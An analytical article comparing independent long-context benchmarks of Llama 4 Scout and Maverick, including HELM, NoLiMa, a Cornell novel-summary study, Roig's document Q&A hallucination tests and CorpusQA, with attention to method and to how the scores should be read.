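Between May 2025 and March 2026, four research groups published tests that included Llama 4 and explained their methods in far more detail than Fiction.live had. Their results seem to contradict each other. Scout answered 85% of multiple-choice questions about novels correctly in one test, but in another its accuracy fell by a quarter with just 2,000 tokens of text. Much of the difference comes from how easily a model can find the right passage by matching words. Most of the inputs were shorter than the 256,000 tokens at which Meta trained Scout, so the tests cover only a small part of the advertised window.

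### Novels with multiple-choice questions

*HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, Stanford University, September 2025) compared eleven models on 100 items from each of five tasks. It limited inputs to 128,000 "tokens" but counted them by splitting the text at spaces, so the actual limit was 128,000 words, or about 170,000 model tokens.

| Task | GPT-4.1 | Maverick | Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fact among many short documents | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
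| Combine facts from several documents | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions on a novel | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Summarise a novel | 0.174 | 0.161 | 0.176 |
| Repeat a given passage from a long conversation | 0.214 | 0.215 | 0.171 |
| Mean | 0.588 | 0.519 | 0.469 |

GPT-4.1 came first, Maverick fifth and Scout eighth. Scout scored highest for summarising novels, but by only 0.002. The measure used, ROUGE-L, counts how much wording a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary, so a summary could score well even if it got a major plot point wrong.

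Scout's 85% on the multiple-choice questions is hard to reconcile with its 15.6% on Fiction.LiveBench. Guessing among four options would give 25%, which explains little of the gap. The options probably help more by giving the model words to look for. In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They hid a sentence about a character in 32,000 tokens of book extracts and asked which character it described, without reusing the sentence's words. The model answered 25.9% of the harder questions correctly, and 87.2% when it was given four names to choose from.

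Models may also be able to answer some of the Stanford test's questions from memory, because it uses published novels. The test renames the main characters, but a model could still recognise some of the books. In one sample question, about *Jurassic Park*, the text still names the company InGen. Fiction.live's serial stories are much less famous, so models are probably less likely to recognise them.

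Mai and Attia tested at only one length, so their scores don't show how much of each model's weakness came from input length. Their ranking has a correlation of 0.90 with Stanford's ranking of general ability, which suggests that much of what they measured was general ability.

Mai and Attia also reviewed the long-context results that developers had published for these models, and found them "neither comprehensive nor comparable". Developers had used different versions of the needle test and of MRCR, and Meta had not specified which needle test it ran. In their review, Mai and Attia mistakenly listed a 10-million-token window for Maverick.

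### Searching without matching words

*NoLiMa* is a needle test in which the question and the hidden sentence share almost no words. For example, the hidden sentence might be "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question might be "Which character has been to Dresden?" To answer, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. In a harder version, the question is about Saxony, the state that contains Dresden.

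To separate a model's knowledge from its ability to read long text, Modarressi and colleagues first compute a base score. They test each question with 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens of surrounding text, keep the best of the three results, and average those best results over all questions. A model's effective length is the longest input at which its score stays above 85% of its base score. Scout's base score is 81.7, so its threshold is 0.85 × 81.7 = 69.4. It scores 72.3 at 1,000 tokens and 61.8 at 2,000, which gives it an effective length of 1,000 tokens, one ten-thousandth of its advertised window. The table shows how much of its base score each model keeps as the text gets longer.

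| Model | Base score | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 88% | 82% | 16K |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 97% | 90% | 84% | 74% | 61% | 44% | 2K |
| Maverick | 90.1 | 91% | 87% | 76% | 54% | 38% | 27% | 2K |
| Scout | 81.7 | 88% | 76% | 62% | 43% | 33% | 26% | 1K |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.9 | 82% | 78% | 73% | 64% | 57% | 48% | Below 1K |

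The effective length can mislead, as GPT-4.1 mini's results show. Its score falls just below 85% of its base score at a shorter length than Scout's does, but then declines slowly. At 32,000 tokens it still has 48% of its base score, while Scout has 26%. If the threshold were half the base score, GPT-4.1 mini would have an effective length of 16,000 tokens and Scout 4,000. The full row of scores is more informative than the effective length alone, though Scout does poorly on both.

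Scout loses 38% of its base score by 4,000 tokens, well within one 8,192-token chunk of its local layers. Temperature scaling has no effect on inputs that short, so a server with the scaling off would have produced the same result. The base score shows that Scout could usually make the connection in a short text, so the extra text must have caused most of the drop. Modarressi and colleagues argue that attention has difficulty picking out a relevant sentence among many others when it shares no words with the question. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which a weak match gets a smaller share of attention as the input grows.

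Llama 3.3 70B also beats both Llama 4 models at every length in the table. On Fiction.LiveBench, the older model had looked about as good as the new ones.

### Steady summaries and lost characters

Scout looks much steadier in a test from Cornell University. In *Too Long, Didn't Model*, Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 40 novels, ten in each of four length ranges. They asked each model to summarise the novel in one sentence per chapter, give every character's last known location, and estimate how much time passes in the story. They ran Scout on rented servers.

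| Scout's score by length of novel | Under 32K | 32K–64K | 64K–128K | Over 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Characters' locations | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Time passed | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

These scores measure a model's consistency rather than its accuracy. Writing correct answers for 40 novels would have cost too much, so Hamilton and colleagues gave each model the chapters one at a time, combined its answers, and compared the result with its answer for the whole book. A score of 1 means the two agree perfectly. If Scout misreads a chapter the same way both times, its score does not drop.

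Scout's steady summary scores are still good news, because some models did much worse on longer novels. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 0.75 on the shortest novels to 0.30 on the longest. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that no model kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, which is too broad a claim given Scout's summary scores. But the summary task is a lenient test. When the models received only the title and author, their average score fell by just a third, perhaps because they remembered some of these old, public-domain books. Their time estimates were no worse without the novel, so the third row provides almost no evidence about reading.

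Tracking characters' locations is closer to what Fiction.LiveBench tests, since the model has to follow a changing situation. Scout's score fell from 0.10 to 0.02, but it started near the bottom, and no model scored above 0.27 at any length. The score also depends partly on how much the two lists of characters overlap. If the chapter-by-chapter list has 40 characters and the whole-novel list has only ten of them, the overlap is 25%, even if all ten locations are right. Longer novels tend to have more minor characters to leave out, so part of the fall may come from listing fewer characters rather than losing track of where they are.

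### Results on repaired software

If faulty software caused Llama 4's poor results, the model should do much better in tests on repaired software. The best evidence on this comes from *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026). The paper tested 35 open models using builds of vLLM from October and December 2025, at least six months after vLLM's developers had fixed the main Llama 4 faults.

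Roig uses templates to turn a database of invented facts into documents, so he knows the right answer to every question and needs no language model to judge the responses. Some questions concern a single document, some require counting or comparing across many, and some ask about things that appear in none of the documents, to test whether the model makes up an answer. He ran each model eight times at each of four randomness settings. The table gives overall accuracy at the best setting.

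| Model | 32K tokens | 128K tokens | 200K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% |
| Maverick | 86.5% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 84.8% | 58.3% | Not tested |
| Scout | 68.3% | 49.9% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 38.4% | Not tested |

When the text grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, Maverick's score fell 22.6 points and Scout's fell 18.4. The median drop among the 26 models Roig tested at both lengths was 10.4. At 200,000 tokens, Scout ranked tenth of eleven models. It also made up answers to 52% of the questions about things that weren't in the documents, and Maverick made up answers to 43%. Qwen3 Next, an Alibaba model that does less computation per token than either, made up answers to 11%.

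Both models declined about twice as much as the typical model, on software that no longer had the known faults. Unless vLLM still ran Llama 4 incorrectly eight months after its release, the models themselves are weak on long inputs. Roig's results don't show how much the early faults lowered the Fiction.LiveBench scores, because he used different questions. He also found signs that software still affected results. At 32,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3.1 made up answers about twice as often on one server as on another, and he suspected that different versions of vLLM caused the difference.

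However, Llama 4 does well in Roig's test compared with earlier Llama models. Both Llama 4 models lost fewer points than Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.3 70B, and Maverick beat Llama 3.3 by more than 20 points at 128,000 tokens. In *NoLiMa*, Llama 3.3 was clearly better. The most likely reason for the difference is that Roig's questions usually name the thing they ask about, so the model can match words. Maverick answered 97% of the single-document questions correctly at 32,000 tokens. Meta may have improved this kind of retrieval without improving the models' ability to find a relevant passage that shares no words with the question.

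Roig works for Kamiwaza AI and devised the test method himself, though he has no obvious stake in how Llama 4 ranks. He notes that nobody has replicated his findings with another method. He also generated the test documents from templates, and they are more uniform than real ones.

### Above 1 million tokens

No outside group appears to have published a test of Scout on inputs longer than 1 million tokens. *LongCodeBench* (2025), a set of programming tasks used to test Scout, has inputs of up to 1 million tokens.

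*CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a suitable test, with question sets built from financial reports, university data and property records at four sizes up to 10 million tokens. A typical question asks how many companies raised more cash from financing than from their operations, which requires a figure from every report. The largest set averages 7.8 million tokens, which would fit in Scout's advertised window. But Lu and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, did not test Scout, and wrote that 4 million tokens already exceeded "any available model's context window". They may have overlooked Scout or not taken the 10-million figure seriously. Cost could also have been a factor, because even the 4-million set averages 3.7 million tokens, slightly more than Amazon's 3.5-million limit for Scout.

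Instead, they tested ways of avoiding such a long input, including two that used Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the model read the documents in pieces and kept notes, it answered 22% of the questions correctly at 4 million tokens and 11% at 10 million. When it received only passages found by a search, it answered 2% and 1% correctly. A model that could really use a 10-million-token window could score much higher.

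### Frontier models near 1 million tokens

Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 90.6% on Fiction.LiveBench at 120,000 tokens, but when it read inputs directly in *CorpusQA*, its accuracy fell from 80.2% at 128,000 tokens to 50.7% at 1 million. The accuracy of MiniMax-M1, an open model, fell from 71.0% to 11.6%.

Newer models have improved unevenly. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) compared 26 models at eight lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. It gave each model one average score for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and another for lengths up to 1 million. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led on the longer range, where its overall score was only 8.5% lower than on the shorter one. The mean decline was 24.3%. A third of the overall score comes from tasks of fixed length, which makes the declines look smaller. On the other hand, some of the models can't accept 1 million tokens, so Huang and colleagues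 cut the middle out of the longest texts for them.

The decline also depends heavily on the task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 at learning a task from examples in its input, even on the longer range. At finding the right passage among eight similar ones, its average fell from 85.0 to 49.7. That second average includes the shorter lengths, where it did well. Taking them out gives its average between 128,000 and 1 million tokens:

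(49.7 × 1,016 − 85.0 × 120) / 896 ≈ 45

Here, in thousands of tokens, 1,016 is the width of the full range, 120 of the shorter range and 896 of the remaining range. Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score therefore fell by nearly half beyond 128,000 tokens, despite the model's 1-million-token window. These results don't cover models released after May 2026.

Another approach is to let the model search the text. *SCOUT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, unrelated to Meta's model, that uses tools to search and read a document and keeps notes on what it finds. The researchers tested it on *LooGLE v2*, a benchmark of legal, financial, gaming and programming texts of up to 2 million tokens. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system answered 78.7% of the questions correctly with about 30,000 tokens per question. Sonnet scored 42.5% when it read the texts directly, though it probably received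 shortened versions of the longest ones. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the models that read the texts directly, scored 68.5% and used about 274,000 tokens per question.
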